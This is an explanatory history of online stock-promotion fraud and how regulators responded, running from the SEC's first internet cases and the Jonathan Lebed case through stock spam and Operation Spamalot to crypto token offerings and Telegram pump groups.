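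The SEC brought its first internet case on 13 March 1995, against the promoters of a proposed worldwide telephone lottery. The SEC (1996) alleged that they had raised over $3 million from about 20,000 people, whom they recruited by telephone, fax and computer networks. A later SEC page, *Pleasure Time, Inc. d/b/a Telephone Information Systems (TIS) Worldwide Lottery Program*, gives lower figures of $1.8 million and 14,000 people. One promoter accepted an order to repay his gains, but he had no money and never had to pay. Other cases that year involved an eel farm and two Costa Rican coconut plantations. In the coconut case, the SEC had to explain what the "InterNet" was, according to Compliance Week.

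The first lawsuit came early, but the SEC took longer to act against paid newsletters. High Growth Publishing Group, for example, ran newsletters on its website from September 1994 to September 1998 without disclosing how much the featured companies paid.

On 14 June 1996 the SEC opened an online complaint centre with a web form and an email address. The SEC (1998) announced its first specialised internet unit, the Office of Internet Enforcement, on 28 July 1998, more than three years after the first case. The unit had three full-time staff. About 125 other SEC lawyers, accountants and analysts, known as the Cyberforce, helped part-time, and some spent an hour or two a week searching the web for fraud. If all 125 had done so, they would have added the equivalent of three to six full-time employees.

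The unit's first big operation was a sweep announced on 28 October 1998, in which the SEC brought 23 actions against 44 people and companies for illegally promoting more than 235 microcaps (SEC, 1998). It accused them of lying about the microcaps or their own independence, or of failing to disclose their pay properly. The promoters had received more than $6.3 million in total, plus nearly two million cheap shares and options.

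Most of the cases relied at least partly on Section 17(b). It suited a small staff because they had to prove only that a promoter had taken payment without properly disclosing it, not that the praise was false. The sanctions were often mild. Several publishers only had to agree to obey the law in future, and one who had promoted a stock in three newsletters paid a $5,000 penalty.

The SEC announced the cases together to attract publicity. A journalist quoted by the SEC Historical Society described the sweeps as a way of "marshaling limited resources". The SEC's online guide to internet fraud received more than 10,000 visits on the day of the announcement. Walker said promoters' disclosures had since improved, though his evidence was the SEC staff's own monitoring of websites.

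### What GAO counted

According to GAO, the complaint centre received 10 to 15 emails a day in 1996, about 120 a day by September 1998 and 200 to 300 a day after the October sweep. GAO called this a "rough indicator" of the growth in internet fraud and cautioned that some complaints had nothing to do with the internet and others did not involve any breach of securities law.

The starting figure was also low partly because the centre had just opened. The rate of complaints quadrupled in the days after the sweep, and publicity must explain most of that jump, because fraud cannot have grown that much in a week. Internet use was also growing quickly, so complaints would have risen even if the share of users who encountered fraud had stayed the same.

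Few complaints led to a new investigation. The Office of Internet Enforcement referred about 800 to other SEC units and agencies during 1998, or about one in 30 if the centre received 100 complaints per working day that year. The others may still have been useful, since many people reported the same scheme and more than half of all complaints related to existing SEC investigations.

By early 1999 the SEC had brought 66 internet cases. GAO counted 32 as largely concluded, meaning that at least one defendant had received a final penalty or order:

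| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Fines, repayment of profits or both | 21 |
| Orders to obey the law, with no payment | 9 |
| Criminal convictions or prison sentences, for seven people in all | 2 |
| Still pending | 34 |

Charles Huttoe headed Systems of Excellence, a supposed maker of video-conferencing equipment. He secretly passed millions of shares to relatives and companies he controlled, then bribed the publishers of an online newsletter to recommend the stock. The company reached a market value of $350 million without selling a product. Huttoe received a 46-month prison sentence in January 1997.

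The total of 66 cases reflects the SEC's choices as well as the amount of fraud. The October sweep alone produced 23 of them. Walker counted 22 cases of bogus investment offerings and 18 of price manipulation, which leaves about 26 for undisclosed promotion, roughly the number that the first two sweeps produced. The outcomes also do not show how much victims lost or recovered.

GAO's survey of the 50 states showed how easily the new fraud crossed borders. Pennsylvania ordered a company that advertised returns of 80% to 160% by mass email to stop selling to state residents, but the company reportedly went on to take about $3 million from some 1,500 people in other states. An English company selling shares in time travel ventures ignored a similar order from California. States with internet fraud programmes brought about three times as many cases as those without, though GAO noted that they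 may also have had more staff or more local fraud. Two of the states without a programme told GAO they had no internet access.

### Jonathan Lebed

In the best-known message board case, the SEC charged a 15-year-old boy from Cedar Grove, New Jersey, over trading that began when he was 14. The settlement order, *Jonathan G. Lebed* (2000), describes 11 trades between August 1999 and February 2000.

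Lebed bought a block of a thinly traded microcap, usually 17% to 46% of that day's volume. He posted 200 to 300 identical messages on Yahoo! Finance message boards under invented names after the market closed, and about as many again the next morning. He sold as the price rose, usually within 24 hours of buying. Sometimes he placed the sell order in advance because he would be at school when the price went up.

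His first trade in Man Sang Holdings went as follows:

1. On 30 December 1999, 100 shares changed hands and the price closed at $1.125.
2. On 5 January 2000 Lebed bought 18,000 shares at $1.375 to $2.00. Total volume that day was 60,700.
3. At 11:46 that night he posted that it was the most undervalued stock in history and would trade above $20 "very soon".
4. On 6 January volume reached 1,074,900 shares and the price touched $4.6875. He sold everything at $3.81 to $4.00, for a profit of $34,959.

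The company had issued no news. Three weeks later he did the same with the same stock and made $37,901.

Lebed settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $285,000, which covered his $272,826 profit on the 11 trades plus interest. *Jonathan Lebed*, a New York Times Magazine article by Michael Lewis (2001), reports that he had made nearly $800,000 from six months of trading and kept about half a million. According to Lewis, the SEC first demanded all of it, then agreed to the final amount after bargaining with Lebed's lawyer. Walker told Lewis that the other profits came from trades the SEC did not consider illegal, but refused to explain the difference.

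### Which law did an opinion break?

In its case against Lebed, the SEC relied on the general ban on securities fraud, which covers false statements of material fact, misleading omissions and manipulative schemes. Section 17(b) did not apply because the SEC did not allege that any company had paid him.

Some message board frauds clearly break that ban. *Empowering Investors in an Electronic Age*, a speech by an SEC commissioner (Unger, 2000), describes how two students used university library computers to post hundreds of messages falsely saying that another company was about to buy NEI Webworld. The stock rose from 13 cents on Friday to $15 on Monday, and the defendants made $364,000.

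Lidsky and Pike (2001), in *Cybergossip or Securities Fraud*, argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech covered most of Lebed's posts. A forecast that a $2 stock will reach $20 is neither true nor false when it is made, and the courts protect opinion and obvious exaggeration, as well as the right to speak anonymously. Lidsky and Pike thought that regular readers knew to expect wild claims in capital letters. They accepted that posters who invent data or claim inside knowledge can commit fraud. Their main complaint was that the SEC never said which of Lebed's trades were fraudulent, so other people could not tell what they were allowed to post.

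The free speech argument is weaker for some of Lebed's words than for others. In a post about Firetector, he wrote that the company was making "TREMENDOUS PROFITS" and that its shares cost less than its net assets. The company's accounts could prove or disprove both claims. He also said he was buying all the shares he could before the price rose to $20. If he already planned to sell the next day, that was a misleading statement about himself.

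Courts had already accepted that kind of case. As the New York Law Journal's *Your Word Is Your Bond* recounts, the Supreme Court held in 1963 that an investment adviser defrauded clients by secretly buying stocks, recommending them and selling into the rise, even if he believed his own advice. In 1979 an appeals court extended the principle to a newspaper columnist. In 2000 the SEC charged three law students with hiding that they owned and were selling the stocks they recommended on a website. But its Lebed order concentrated on his baseless predictions and did not discuss whether he had disclosed his holdings. Lidsky and Pike noted that he had disclosed them at least once, for Firetector.

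Lewis asked Walker and Levitt, who was about to step down as SEC chairman, what manipulation meant. Walker said it was promoting a stock to raise its price artificially, and that an artificial price was one caused by something other than ordinary market forces. Lewis considered this circular, but his article is sympathetic to Lebed. A Money magazine investigation, summarised by the journalists' organisation IRE (2001), found that two years before he became famous, Lebed had promoted questionable stocks run by a known swindler.

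The uncertainty remained in 2024, when the law review article *Finfluencers and The Reasonable Retail Investor* described a grey area around online promoters who make no clear false statement. Recent prosecutions have focused on what promoters say about their own holdings and plans.

### Did complaints outgrow the investigators?

GAO warned in March 1999 that complaints might grow until the SEC could not respond to every credible one. The SEC's New York office had also lost 54% of its 137 enforcement employees between 1996 and 1998, many of them to better-paid private jobs.

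| Date | Complaints a day | Internet cases since 1995 | Part-time Cyberforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1999 | 200 to 300 | 66 | About 125 |
| 2000 | About 200 (May) | More than 180 (September) | About 250 (May) |

Complaints to the SEC's enforcement complaint centre stopped rising, while the number of cases nearly tripled in 18 months. Unger reported that Congress had added $12.5 million to the SEC's budget for internet enforcement, to pay for more staff and automated searches. The SEC's case list, *Archived Internet-Related Litigation and Administrative Proceedings Announcements*, has about 120 entries for 2000 and fewer than 50 for 1999, although some cases appear more than once. By March 2001 the SEC had carried out five internet sweeps and filed over 200 cases (SEC, 2001).

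GAO's warning had already partly come true when GAO issued it. SEC officials told GAO in 1999 that they could not pursue every credible allegation, and staff in San Francisco said they often chose well-publicised cases that would deter others. Even at the faster pace of 1999 and 2000, the SEC brought roughly one internet case for every 600 complaints. The stock market fall in the spring of 2000 probably helped too, as slower trading may have helped with penny stocks a decade earlier.

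The SEC acted fastest when the lie was obvious. In April 1999 someone posted a fake news page reporting a takeover of PairGain Technologies, and the FBI arrested a PairGain employee within two weeks. The SEC sued over NEI Webworld within four weeks. It settled with Lebed more than seven months after his last trade in the case, even though its staff had questioned him for a day when he was 14, before any of the 11 trades. Lebed told Lewis that the officials had mainly asked whether anyone was paying him to promote stocks, that nobody had told him to stop, and that he had started trading again two or three months after the interview.

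## Email stock spam and Operation Spamalot

The SEC could name and sue the publishers of the paid newsletters of the 1990s, but stock spam, unsolicited mass email that promotes a share, usually came under a false name from a stranger's infected computer. Richardson's *Stock Spam Effectiveness Monitor* (2004), a website that logged the stock tips sent to one man's email addresses, recorded an increase in such messages from 3% of his spam in 2004 to about 15% within three years. In March 2007 the SEC halted trading in 35 of the promoted stocks on a single morning, although it had not yet charged anyone with promoting them.

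### A boiler room without brokers

The scheme needed cheap shares in a little-known company. Most of these companies traded on Pink Sheets, which had replaced the printed price list of the 1980s with an electronic one and set no standards for the companies it quoted. The promoter bought shares quietly or got them from insiders, then hired a spammer. The spammer sent millions of messages through a botnet, a network of computers that criminals control with malicious software. The promoter sold the shares while the messages were still arriving.

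The SEC's 2007 case against two Texans, Darrel Uselton and his uncle Jack, gives an idea of the costs. ABC News' *Crooks Used Botnets, Spam in Stock Scheme* reported the SEC's allegation that they cheated investors out of more than $4.6 million in 20 months by selling shares they had obtained from at least 13 companies. According to the SEC's complaint, they paid their main spammer about $1.5 million, roughly a third of that sum. The money paid for enormous numbers of emails, sent in a way that hid who was behind them.

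SEC enforcement director Thomsen (2007), in *Remarks at "Operation Spamalot" Press Conference*, called these operations "electronic boiler rooms". The spammers' sales pitch was similar to a boiler room's, but Stratton Oakmont's brokers could keep a customer for years and refuse his sell orders. Spammers had no customer accounts and did not know who had bought. As with message board tips, victims placed orders through their own brokers, so the cold call rule did not apply. Spammers could not stop victims from selling, so they had to sell before the victims did.

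He also did not need a reply. Frieder and Zittrain (2007) pointed out in *Spam Works* that most spammers ask the reader to send money to somebody, which gives investigators a payment to follow. A stock spammer only asks the reader to buy shares on the open market.

### Apparel Manufacturing Associates

At least three waves of email promoted Apparel Manufacturing Associates, a small Connecticut company that described its business as fashion and music. The first message, *Red Hot Stock Watch ud* (2006), signed "Tabatha Terryn", posed as a note to a friend called Emile. It promised "huge news" within a day or two and ended with a string of proverbs, probably to confuse spam filters. The second wave, in December, became the SEC's main example. The December prices and volumes below come from the SEC (2007).

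| Date | Price | Shares traded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 23 October 2006 | $0.10, according to the email | | "Emile" email |
| Fri 15 December | $0.06 | 3,500 | Last trading day before the weekend campaign |
| Mon 18 December | Above $0.19 | 484,568 | First trading day after it |
| Wed 20 December | $0.45 | | Highest price the SEC cited |
| Wed 27 December | $0.10 | 65,350 | The rise is nearly over |
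| Tue 16 January 2007 | $0.28, according to the email | | Third wave |
| Thu 8 March | | | SEC suspends trading |

The value of shares traded rose from $210 on Friday to between $29,000 and $95,000 on Monday, depending on when in the day people bought. One of the emails behind the increase, *Touchdown Equity Report* (2006), reached a mailing list at 2:17 a.m. on Monday, hours before the market opened. It gave the price as 6 cents and said "We're taking it all the way to $1.00".

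Someone who put $1,000 into the stock at 19 cents on Monday could have sold for almost $2,400 on Wednesday. By the following Wednesday the shares were worth about $530. Someone who invested $1,000 at 45 cents would have had about $220 left by then.

The third message, *older reversion huggins odium g* (2007), used the December rise as a selling point. "We took APPM from 6 Cents to $ 0.28," it said, and it promised $2.00 this time. Paragraphs copied from news stories about a plane crash and a wildfire appeared below the tip. The email also quoted a company press release about a new music division. The same people may not have sent all three emails, but somebody evidently thought the stock was worth promoting again.

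### How well the emails worked

Outsiders can rarely measure how people respond to a fraud's advertising, but stock prices and trading volumes are recorded every day, so researchers compared them with the dates of the emails.

Böhme and Holz's *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets* (2006) used emails about 391 stocks from Richardson's archive, but usable prices were available for only 111, covering November 2004 to February 2006. The study measured abnormal returns, the part of a price change that the wider market does not explain. John Levine's blog post *Does pump and dump spam work?* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2006) gives the averages as a gain of 1.7% on the day of the email, followed by −0.9%, +0.9%, −1.1% and −0.9% on the next four days, which left the stock slightly below where it had started. Trading also increased with the number of emails.

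Frieder and Zittrain began with 1.8 million spam messages, nearly all from a newsgroup where people around the world reported junk email. They used software to pick out messages that contained the word "stock" and something resembling a ticker symbol, then checked these in groups by hand. They found more than 500 stocks promoted between January 2004 and July 2005, which they compared with 525 randomly chosen Pink Sheets stocks that nobody had promoted.

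The main results cover the half of the campaigns with the most concentrated emailing. A spammer who bought the day before a campaign and sold on its heaviest day would have gained 4.29% on average before costs. Someone who bought at the close on the heaviest day and sold two days after the emails stopped would have lost 5.37%. Over the same period, a randomly chosen stock without spam gained 2.44%.

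Frieder and Zittrain matched each promoted stock with a small Nasdaq stock that had risen by a similar amount. The promoted stocks did significantly worse afterwards, which suggests that their fall was not just an ordinary correction after a rise that the spammers had noticed but not caused.

The spammer's profit is hypothetical, because Frieder and Zittrain could not see who was trading. It is also small. At a margin of 4.29%, the Useltons would have had to sell about $35 million of shares to recover what they paid their spammer, so they must have got their shares well below the market price. They needed the emails mainly to find enough buyers, and any rise in the price was extra profit. Hanke and Hauser (2008), in *On the effects of stock spam e-mails*, also found that liquidity, the ease of selling without moving the price, was central to the scheme. Sending spam on successive days kept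 up demand and gave the promoter more time to sell.

Very few recipients had to respond. The most heavily promoted stock in Frieder and Zittrain's sample was China World Trade, with $36,842 of trading on its heaviest day. If we guess that each buyer spent $100 and that the spammers sent 10 million emails, about 36 in every million recipients responded. At that volume, a promoter who made every sale that day would have taken in just over a third of a cent per email. Under the break-even rule, the scheme worked only because each email cost less than that to send.

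Apparel Manufacturing was therefore an extreme case. Its price more than tripled in one trading day, while the average campaign moved prices by a few percent. The promised price of $1.00 may have helped, since Nelson, Price and Rountree (2013) found larger jumps in price and volume when emails gave optimistic target prices (*Are Individual Investors Influenced by the Optimism and Credibility of Stock Spam*).

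### Disclosure in the small print

In 1998 the SEC could win a case against a newsletter by showing that its publisher had hidden a payment. Many spammers stopped hiding such payments. Frieder and Zittrain found emails stating that a third party had paid the sender and that both were likely to be selling the stock. Packet Storm reported on a "German Stock Insider" email whose sender disclosed a fee of €10,000, apparently because a disclaimer made the email look more like a genuine research report.

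Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), in *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails*, tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest affected trading in the promoted stocks. They took 41,135 emails from Richardson's archive, dated November 2004 to August 2007, and labelled about 2,000 by hand to train a program that classified the rest. About 60% of the emails disclosed a conflict of interest. The researchers then compared trading in stocks whose promoters always disclosed with trading in the others.

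Spam raised trading less in the stocks with disclosure. On the heaviest day of a campaign, the increase was about 28% smaller on the study's logarithmic measure. But the comparison group included stocks that both kinds of spammer had promoted, which had the most trading, so some of the gap may be due to differences in campaign size.

The price rise differed by 0.3 of a percentage point between stocks whose emails included a disclosure and stocks whose emails did not, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Buyers were no better off when the emails included a disclosure. From the heaviest day to five days after the campaign, relative to the market, stocks with disclosure fell 12.0% and stocks without it fell 6.8%.

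Disclosure therefore seems to put off some buyers without protecting those who go ahead. Some buyers may not have read the notice, which was in small print at the end of the message. Others may have understood it and hoped to sell before the price fell, as a few could have done in Apparel Manufacturing. *Touted stocks who can think of it*, an analysis of German investors, supports the second explanation. More than a third of the affected investors bought into more than one such scheme, 11% did so at least four times, and about 30% of the investments made money.

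Disclosure also gives the promoter a legal defence. Frieder and Zittrain suggested requiring an extra step before people could buy penny stocks, as the cold call rule had done for telephone sales, or banning conflicted promotion outright. They conceded that a cooling-off period might only lead spammers to run longer campaigns.

### Operation Spamalot

The SEC had suspended trading over spam before, one company at a time. For example, it halted trading in Courtside Products, a Spokane maker of sports bags whose shares cost less than half a cent. The company said it did not know who had sent the emails, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SEC halts trading in Courtside Products*.

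On 8 March 2007 the SEC used the same power to halt trading in 35 companies until 21 March, a period of ten business days, in an action it called Operation Spamalot. The SEC said spammers were sending 100 million stock emails a week. Frieder and Zittrain had reached the same figure by taking 15% of an estimated 730 million weekly spam messages, according to Newswise's *Professor beware spammed stock touting schemes*.

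The SEC can suspend trading in a stock if it has serious doubts about whether the public information on the company is accurate and adequate. It does not have to show who wrote an email or who profited. In *Remarks at Press Conference on 'Operation Spamalot'*, SEC chairman Cox (2007) acknowledged that the agency had charged no companies or promoters. Officials said they knew who was behind the spam but would not give names, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *SEC Goes After Scam E-Mails on Stock* (2007). Proving a case against those people would have taken much longer than suspending the stocks, and some of the emails were still going out.

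In *Remarks at "Operation Spamalot" Press Conference*, Schonfeld (2007), the head of the SEC's New York office, said that staff had reviewed hundreds of emails and found false claims about patents, mining rights, acquisitions and revenues. The suspensions were meant to cut off the spammers' supply of saleable stock and to warn the public. He estimated losses on the 35 stocks in the tens of millions of dollars, or at least half a million per stock. Frieder and Zittrain had estimated that a typical campaign involved less than $100,000, so either the SEC had picked the worst cases or one of the estimates is badly off.

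The effects of a suspension could last longer than its ten days. Brokers had been quoting these companies' shares on an "unsolicited" basis, which exempted them from checking the company first. Once the suspension ended, SEC Rule 15c2-11 barred brokers from quoting the shares until they had met its requirements for information about the company. In principle, the shares of a company that could not supply that information would have remained unquoted.

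The suspension kept all shareholders from selling for two weeks, including those who had never seen an email. It also came too late for people who bought Apparel Manufacturing in December, because the price had collapsed more than two months before the suspension. Jerry Janik, who ran a small Maryland company called CTR Investments & Consulting, denied any connection with the emails and said the halt was already causing him problems (Johnson, 2007, *SEC puts hold on suspect stocks*). An SEC spokeswoman said the agency was not accusing the companies of making the false statements (Computerwoche, *SEC suspends trading of pump and dump spam companies*).

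According to the SEC, the Useltons had promoted the stock of Leatt Corporation, a South African maker of neck braces for motorsport. Leatt waited more than three years before the SEC told it, in June 2010, that the investigation was over and that staff recommended no action (Leatt Corporation, 2010).

It is unclear how many of the 35 companies were innocent. Virus Bulletin's *SEC halts trading in spammed stocks* (2007) said the companies were usually unconnected to the spammers, but the two best-documented prosecutions suggest closer ties. The Useltons got their shares from the companies, and the chief executive of China World Trade later went to prison for arranging spam campaigns.

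### What happened to the spam

The SEC (2007) declared success in October, crediting its suspensions with a 30% fall in stock spam. Security companies, which filter email for businesses, had their own counts. *SEC makes inroads against financial spam* (Hartford Business Journal) reported Symantec's, and *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?* (Prince, 2007) reported figures from Marshal and Sophos.

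| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spam complaints to the SEC | 166,741 (February 2007) | 67,785 (September 2007) |
| Stock emails a day in Richardson's archive | 51.1 | 7.6 (to August 2007) |
| Financial spam as a share of all spam, Symantec | 30% (second half of 2006) | 13% (end of September 2007) |
| Stock spam as a share of all spam, Marshal | 50% (February 2007) | 5% (June 2007) |
| Stock spam as a share of all spam, Sophos | About 25% | About 25% (June 2007) |

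The complaints began to fall before the operation. They peaked at 221,036 in December 2006 and were down by about a quarter in January and February. They fell by another quarter in March, the month of the suspensions, and kept falling through June. By February 2008 they had fallen to 53,785, according to the SEC (2008).

The 30% fall was in financial spam's share of all spam. Symantec reported that this share went from 30% to 21% in the first half of 2007 and that total spam was growing. If the total had grown by 20%, the number of financial messages would have dropped by only 16%.

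Hu and colleagues compared campaigns before and after the operation. On the day of heaviest spam, the average return on promoted stocks fell from 1.3% above the market to 1.2% below it, and the number of companies promoted each month fell from 27.8 to 7.2. They concluded that the crackdown had worked, but they had only 35 later campaigns to compare with 640 earlier ones, and all the emails came from one man's inboxes. Richardson's software recognised stock spam by its vocabulary, so it may have missed messages that hid their text in pictures or attachments, which were becoming common.

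Spammers could still mount a large campaign. On 9 August 2007 the email company Postini recorded its busiest day for spam in the two years it had been counting, according to Kiplinger's *Stock-Scam Crackdown*. The messages promoted Prime Time Group, whose shares rose 25% to 11 cents, fell 36% the next day, and were at 2 cents by October.

### Suspensions, filters, the CAN-SPAM Act and arrests

There is less evidence that the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 reduced stock spam than there is for the other measures. The Act bans false sender information and misleading subject lines, and it requires commercial emails to identify themselves as advertisements, give a postal address and let the recipient opt out. It does not prohibit unsolicited email. Stock spam grew several-fold after Congress passed the Act, and Frieder and Zittrain found that the messages ignored its labelling and opt-out rules. Stock promoters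 are harder to trace than companies selling pills by email, because they don't need customers to be able to contact them. No study has separated the Act's effect from other changes at the time, so it may have prevented some spam.

The Act was more useful to prosecutors. Alan Ralsky of Michigan, the self-proclaimed "Godfather of Spam", ran an operation that sent billions of emails promoting Chinese penny stocks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Detroit Spammer and Four Co-Conspirators Plead Guilty* describes the case as the department's largest CAN-SPAM prosecution up to then. Ralsky's son-in-law handled the finances, another man directed the share trading, and How Wai John Hui, China World Trade's chief executive, represented the companies whose stock the group promoted. The group used false sender details and relayed messages through other people's computers to get past filters.

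In November 2009 a federal judge sentenced Ralsky and Hui to 51 months each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Detroit Spammer and Three Co-Conspirators Sentenced*. The case cannot explain the decline in 2007, because the scheme ran from January 2004 to September 2005, before stock spam peaked, and the indictment came in December 2007, after most of the decline. Fear of arrest may have affected other spammers. The Useltons' payments to their spammer covered only 2005 and 2006, and if their campaign stopped at the end of 2006, its end may account for some of the drop in complaints that winter.

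Filters are harder to assess because they improved continuously. A spammer with a botnet can compensate for filtering by sending more messages, though he needs to send 100 times as many if a filter stops 99 in 100. Spammers also began sending pictures of text, which became common from 2005, and some switched to PDF attachments once filters could read the pictures. Marshal's director of product management named better filters as one possible reason for the decline, along with law enforcement and overuse of the technique. Most of the fall that Marshal measured came in four weeks around June, about three months after the suspensions. That timing fits a change in filtering or in how spammers packaged their messages at least as well as it fits a response to the SEC.

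The suspensions affected the money more directly, because a promoter who still held shares on 8 March could not sell them for two weeks. This mattered most for stocks like Apparel Manufacturing, which spammers promoted more than once, because a campaign that lasts a few days is usually over before the SEC can act. The best evidence that the operation had some effect is how quickly complaints fell that month, though part of that effect could have come from publicity that made people more careful about buying.

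Suspension had a limited effect on the companies. Kiplinger found that 38 of the 39 stocks the SEC had suspended before its October action were trading again. It blamed unscrupulous brokers, although an honest company could also have produced the missing information. Suspension also posed little threat to other promoters. Spammers had been promoting about 28 companies a month in Richardson's archive alone, so the 35 suspensions covered little more than a month's worth of stocks, and the SEC added only a handful over the next seven months.

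Sophos's Graham Cluley called the suspensions a "minor inconvenience" and told Prince that spammers had picked other stocks, including some outside the SEC's jurisdiction. The German emails are consistent with this, as is the case of Prime Time Group, which traded on the OTC Bulletin Board, where none of the 35 companies had traded. These are only two examples, and Cluley's company sold spam filters, but the shift they suggest resembles what penny stock brokers did when they raised their prices above $5.

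Kiplinger reported that promoters were also turning to glossy mailers, newspaper advertisements and commercials on the business channel CNBC. Connect-A-Jet had advertised on CNBC, and Pink Sheets put a skull and crossbones beside its quote before the SEC suspended the stock on 1 October 2007. Pink Sheets' chief executive, Cromwell Coulson, complained that the SEC had taken two weeks to act and urged it to suspend stocks on suspicion of fraud.

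The SEC moved somewhat in that direction. On 4 October it suspended trading in three companies that had all changed their names on the same day in August. It described them as "susceptible" to spam but did not say that anyone had promoted them yet. In March 2008 it suspended trading in three more companies whose promoters had used internet videos as well as email, and it later did the same to stocks that promoters pushed on social media.

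## Crypto token offerings and pump groups

The SEC could halt 35 spammed stocks in one morning because they traded on a US market under rules it enforced. Cryptocurrencies are digital assets whose ownership is recorded on a shared computer ledger, or blockchain. They trade day and night on exchanges around the world, and in 2017 no agency clearly had the power to halt them. Two schemes flourished. In one, fraudsters created a new token and sold it on false claims. In the other, they ran chat groups in which thousands of people waited for the organiser to name an existing coin at a set minute, then rushed to buy it.

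### Selling a token on false claims

An initial coin offering is a sale of newly created tokens, usually for bitcoin or ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies. The seller publishes a "white paper" describing a planned product, and buyers hope to use the tokens in that product or resell them at a profit. Creating a token costs little, and the seller starts with the whole supply, much as a boiler room did with its house stocks. Unlike a boiler room, the seller needs no licensed salespeople and can take payments from buyers anywhere in the world, which no bank can reverse.

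In September 2017, the SEC brought its first fraud case over a token offering. It sued Maksim Zaslavskiy, a Brooklyn businessman, over one token supposedly backed by property and another supposedly backed by diamonds. The SEC alleged that he owned neither property nor diamonds and that buyers never received any tokens. He also claimed to have raised $2 million to $4 million when he had raised about $300,000.

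In December 2017 the SEC won an asset freeze against the promoters of PlexCoin, who had promised a profit of 1,354% in 29 days and raised up to $15 million. The main promoter lived in Quebec, where a tribunal had already ordered him to stop. Promoters could have told the same kind of lies to sell mining shares in the 1980s.

### A pump by the clock

Pump groups mostly use Telegram, a messaging app that lets an organiser broadcast to any number of subscribers under an alias, or Discord, a similar chat service. The organiser recruits members on forums such as Reddit. Once the group is large enough, typically more than 1,000 members, he announces the date, time and exchange of the next pump but keeps the name of the coin secret until the last moment.

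*The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Xu and Livshits, 2018) reconstructs one pump from its messages and trades. On 14 November 2018, at least four Telegram channels targeted BVB, an abandoned coin for supporters of the German football club Borussia Dortmund, on the New Zealand exchange Cryptopia.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 19:30 | A few trades in a coin that hardly ever trades, possibly the organisers buying |
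| 19:30:04 | The fastest channel names the coin, in a picture that software cannot easily read |
| Within a second | The first purchase goes through, probably from an automated program |
| About 19:30:22 | The price peaks at roughly three times its starting level |
| 19:30:23 | The slowest channel names the coin |
| About 19:33:30 | The price is below its starting level |

Members who relied on the slowest channel could not have made money, because the price had already peaked when they learned the coin's name. The largest channel had 12,333 members and 1,376 people viewed its announcement, but the pump produced only 322 trades. Purchases totaled only about 1.06 bitcoin, or roughly $6,000.

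Larger pump groups could move the prices of larger coins. On 4 July 2018, a group called Big Pump Signal sent its more than 70,000 followers six reminders of an upcoming pump, then announced three seconds before 7 p.m. that the coin was Nexus. About 28,800 people saw the message. Li, Shin and Wang (2025), in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, found that the price jumped 52% almost at once. Ten minutes later, anyone who had bought at the peak was down 24.5%, although the price was still about 15% higher than before the pump.

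Some pump groups sell or award early access to the coin's name. Mega Pump Group sent the name half a second early to members who had recruited four others, and 3.5 seconds early to those who had recruited 50. Organisers also tell members to hold the coin for several minutes, never to sell below the current price, and to promote it in the exchange's chat room so that outsiders buy. These instructions give the people who bought first more buyers to sell to, as boiler rooms did by stalling clients who wanted to sell.

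### Who wins and who loses

Li and colleagues measured how returns depended on when traders bought. They had trading data on 500 pumps on the exchanges Binance, Bittrex and Yobit between May 2017 and August 2018. They also studied 1,496 pumps on PancakeSwap, a decentralised exchange where traders deal with a program on a blockchain instead of a company. PancakeSwap's public ledger let them follow each trader's account.

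| Time of purchase | Average return, three exchanges | Average return, PancakeSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes before the announcement | +17.7% | +152.4% |
| First 10 seconds after it | +6.5% | +63.5% |
| 11 to 20 seconds | +1.6% | +23.2% |
| 21 to 30 seconds | −0.6% | +9.8% |
| 31 to 40 seconds | −1.2% | −1.4% |
| 41 to 50 seconds | −1.9% | −11.2% |
| 51 to 60 seconds | −2.0% | −15.9% |

The PancakeSwap figures come from actual trades, with any coins still unsold after ten minutes valued at the price at that point. The figures for the three exchanges assume that everyone waited ten seconds and then sold at the going price, because buyers could not be matched with sellers. Neither column deducts fees.

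The table understates how badly buyers did, because it averages over pumps and few people bought in the early seconds. Li and colleagues also averaged over the individual purchases of PancakeSwap traders who had not bought in advance. About 95% of these traders' entries into pumps came more than 20 seconds after the announcement, and those entries lost 41% on average. Even the faster entries lost 9.5%.

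People who bought before the announcement made about one bitcoin (then worth around $10,000) per pump on the three exchanges and about $1,300 per pump on PancakeSwap. Xu and Livshits estimated that organisers made 199.5 bitcoin, or $1.1 million, from 348 pumps in a later period, a little over $3,000 per pump. Three-quarters of that came from 51 pumps on Binance, the largest exchange. Organisers made about $300 from each of the 102 pumps on Yobit, a Russian exchange. Both estimates assume that early buyers were insiders, but some may not have been.

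Members still joined further pumps. Traders who bought late and made money were 14 percentage points more likely than late buyers who lost money to join the same channel's next pump, and they then lost more on average. Li and colleagues found that people who traded often or favoured very cheap coins were also more likely to take part. They interpreted this as overconfidence and a taste for gambling. Many of the Germans who bought touted shares also seem to have hoped to sell before the price fell.

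Most of the channels that Li and colleagues studied had the word "pump" in their names, and the organisers rarely spread false news about a coin, so members knew that the price was about to rise for no good reason. But they did not know how poor their odds were. Organisers who announced a target promised an average gain of 212%, while the average pump on the three exchanges raised the price by a little over 25%. After a pump, organisers typically published only the lowest and highest prices, as if members had bought at one and sold at the other. Jonathan Lebed's defenders could say that he made wild forecasts on an open message board, whereas a pump organiser urges people to hold while he sells to them.

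### How many pumps were there?

Estimates of the number of crypto pumps depend on what researchers count. Xu and Livshits collected only pumps with a countdown and found 412 between June 2018 and February 2019, about two a day. Li and colleagues read every message in the channels they could find and identified 1,747 pumps on company-run exchanges over 16 months.

*An Examination of the Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Ecosystem* (Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues, 2019) used a broader definition and analysed about 3,400 pump signals from Telegram and Discord in the first half of 2018. Of the Telegram signals, 88% were "obscured" pumps, which avoided the word "pump" and usually gave a coin and a target price with no countdown. The paper measured success as the largest five-minute price rise in the 48 hours before and after each signal. The median was 5.1% on Telegram and 3.5% on Discord. Over the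 six months, the typical rise shrank by about half on Telegram and by 60% on Discord, though not for openly organised pumps.

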